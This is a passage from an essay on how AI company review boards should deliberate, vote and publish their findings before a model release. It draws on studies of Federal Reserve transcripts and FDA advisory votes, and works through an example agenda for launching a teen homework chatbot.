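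Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said before and after they learned about the transcripts. Afterward, members were less likely to voice disagreement with the interest rates that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) found a benefit as well. It used software to sort members' remarks by topic, and compared newer members with experienced ones because newcomers have more of a reputation to build. After 1993 the newcomers seemed better prepared. They covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the economy. But when it discussed interest rates, they debated less and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. Newcomers also gained influence over what their colleagues discussed afterwards,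 which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. Neither paper shows whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that delaying the publication of transcripts may not be enough to keep an AI board's members candid. Federal Reserve members became more cautious even though their words would not be published for five years. A five-year delay would also make an AI board's transcripts much less useful, because the company would probably have replaced the model long before then. Immediate publication would help outsiders most, but it would put the most pressure on members and could reveal weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

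A summary at release seems the best compromise. It would give the exact questions, the number of votes on each side, any conditions, and the main reasons for and against, without names. OpenAI published less than this about its advisory group's review of GPT-6 Astra. The company could release a fuller record once it had fixed the weaknesses.

Whether to publish each member's vote depends on whom the members might be trying to please. The FDA has always kept its advisers' votes public. Urfalino and Costa suggest that this makes sense because critics fear that advisers collude with drug companies, and secrecy would protect such collusion. A secret ballot is better for people who might suffer for voting honestly. Employees on an AI board are in that position if the chief executive decides their promotions, so the chief executive should see the count and the reasons but not who voted which way.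 The case for publishing names is stronger for outside experts who do paid work for the company. On a small board, people may guess how each member voted even if the ballot is secret.

### An agenda for one release

Suppose a company wants to release a homework chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds on 1 June and hasn't announced it yet. The board is made up of the child psychologist, the security engineer and the lawyer from the earlier example, plus a chair who doesn't vote.

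| Date | What happens | What people write down |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | The chief executive submits the plan and agrees to the conditions for delay | The intended date, a restricted alternative and the findings that would delay the launch |
| 13 April | Members receive the test results and read them alone | Their main concerns, gaps in the tests and a provisional vote, for the chair only |
| 20 April, first hour | Members go through the evidence without saying what they prefer | One list of facts for and against each option |
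| 20 April, second hour | The member with the most doubts opens the discussion, and the chair gives an opinion last | Questions that nobody could answer |
| 20 April, end | Members vote privately and at the same moment on each option | The count, each member's reasons and any minority opinion |
| By 27 April | The chief executive answers every objection | The decision, with reasons and any new date |
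| On release | The company publishes a summary | The questions, votes, conditions and main reasons, without names |

The board would delay the launch if the chatbot failed to direct teenagers to help in more than 1% of the test conversations where they hint at self-harm, or if at least two members thought a common use left out of the tests could cause serious harm. The launch would then wait for new tests, which would have the same 1% limit.

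The testers report four failures in 1,000 conversations, or 0.4%, and all three members provisionally vote to launch. Because they agree, the chair asks each of them for the strongest fact on the other side. The engineer says that no test conversation was longer than ten messages. The psychologist says that teenagers in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. Neither had thought their own fact important enough to oppose the launch, but together the two facts mean that the tests may have missed the conversations teenagers in distress would have. The psychologist and the lawyer consider this gap serious, so the launch has to wait. The engineer, who expects the short tests to be a good guide to longer conversations, writes a minority opinion.

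The testers then run 200 long conversations, and the chatbot fails in nine of them, or 4.5%. The company doesn't release the chatbot until engineers have fixed the fault and the failure rate in a new round of long conversations is below the limit.

This outcome depends on what the chief executive agreed to on 6 April, because meeting rules make no difference if the company refuses to change its decision. If the company had promised the launch to a large customer and refused any delay, the members could have held the same meeting and found the same gap, and the chatbot would still have gone on sale on 1 June.
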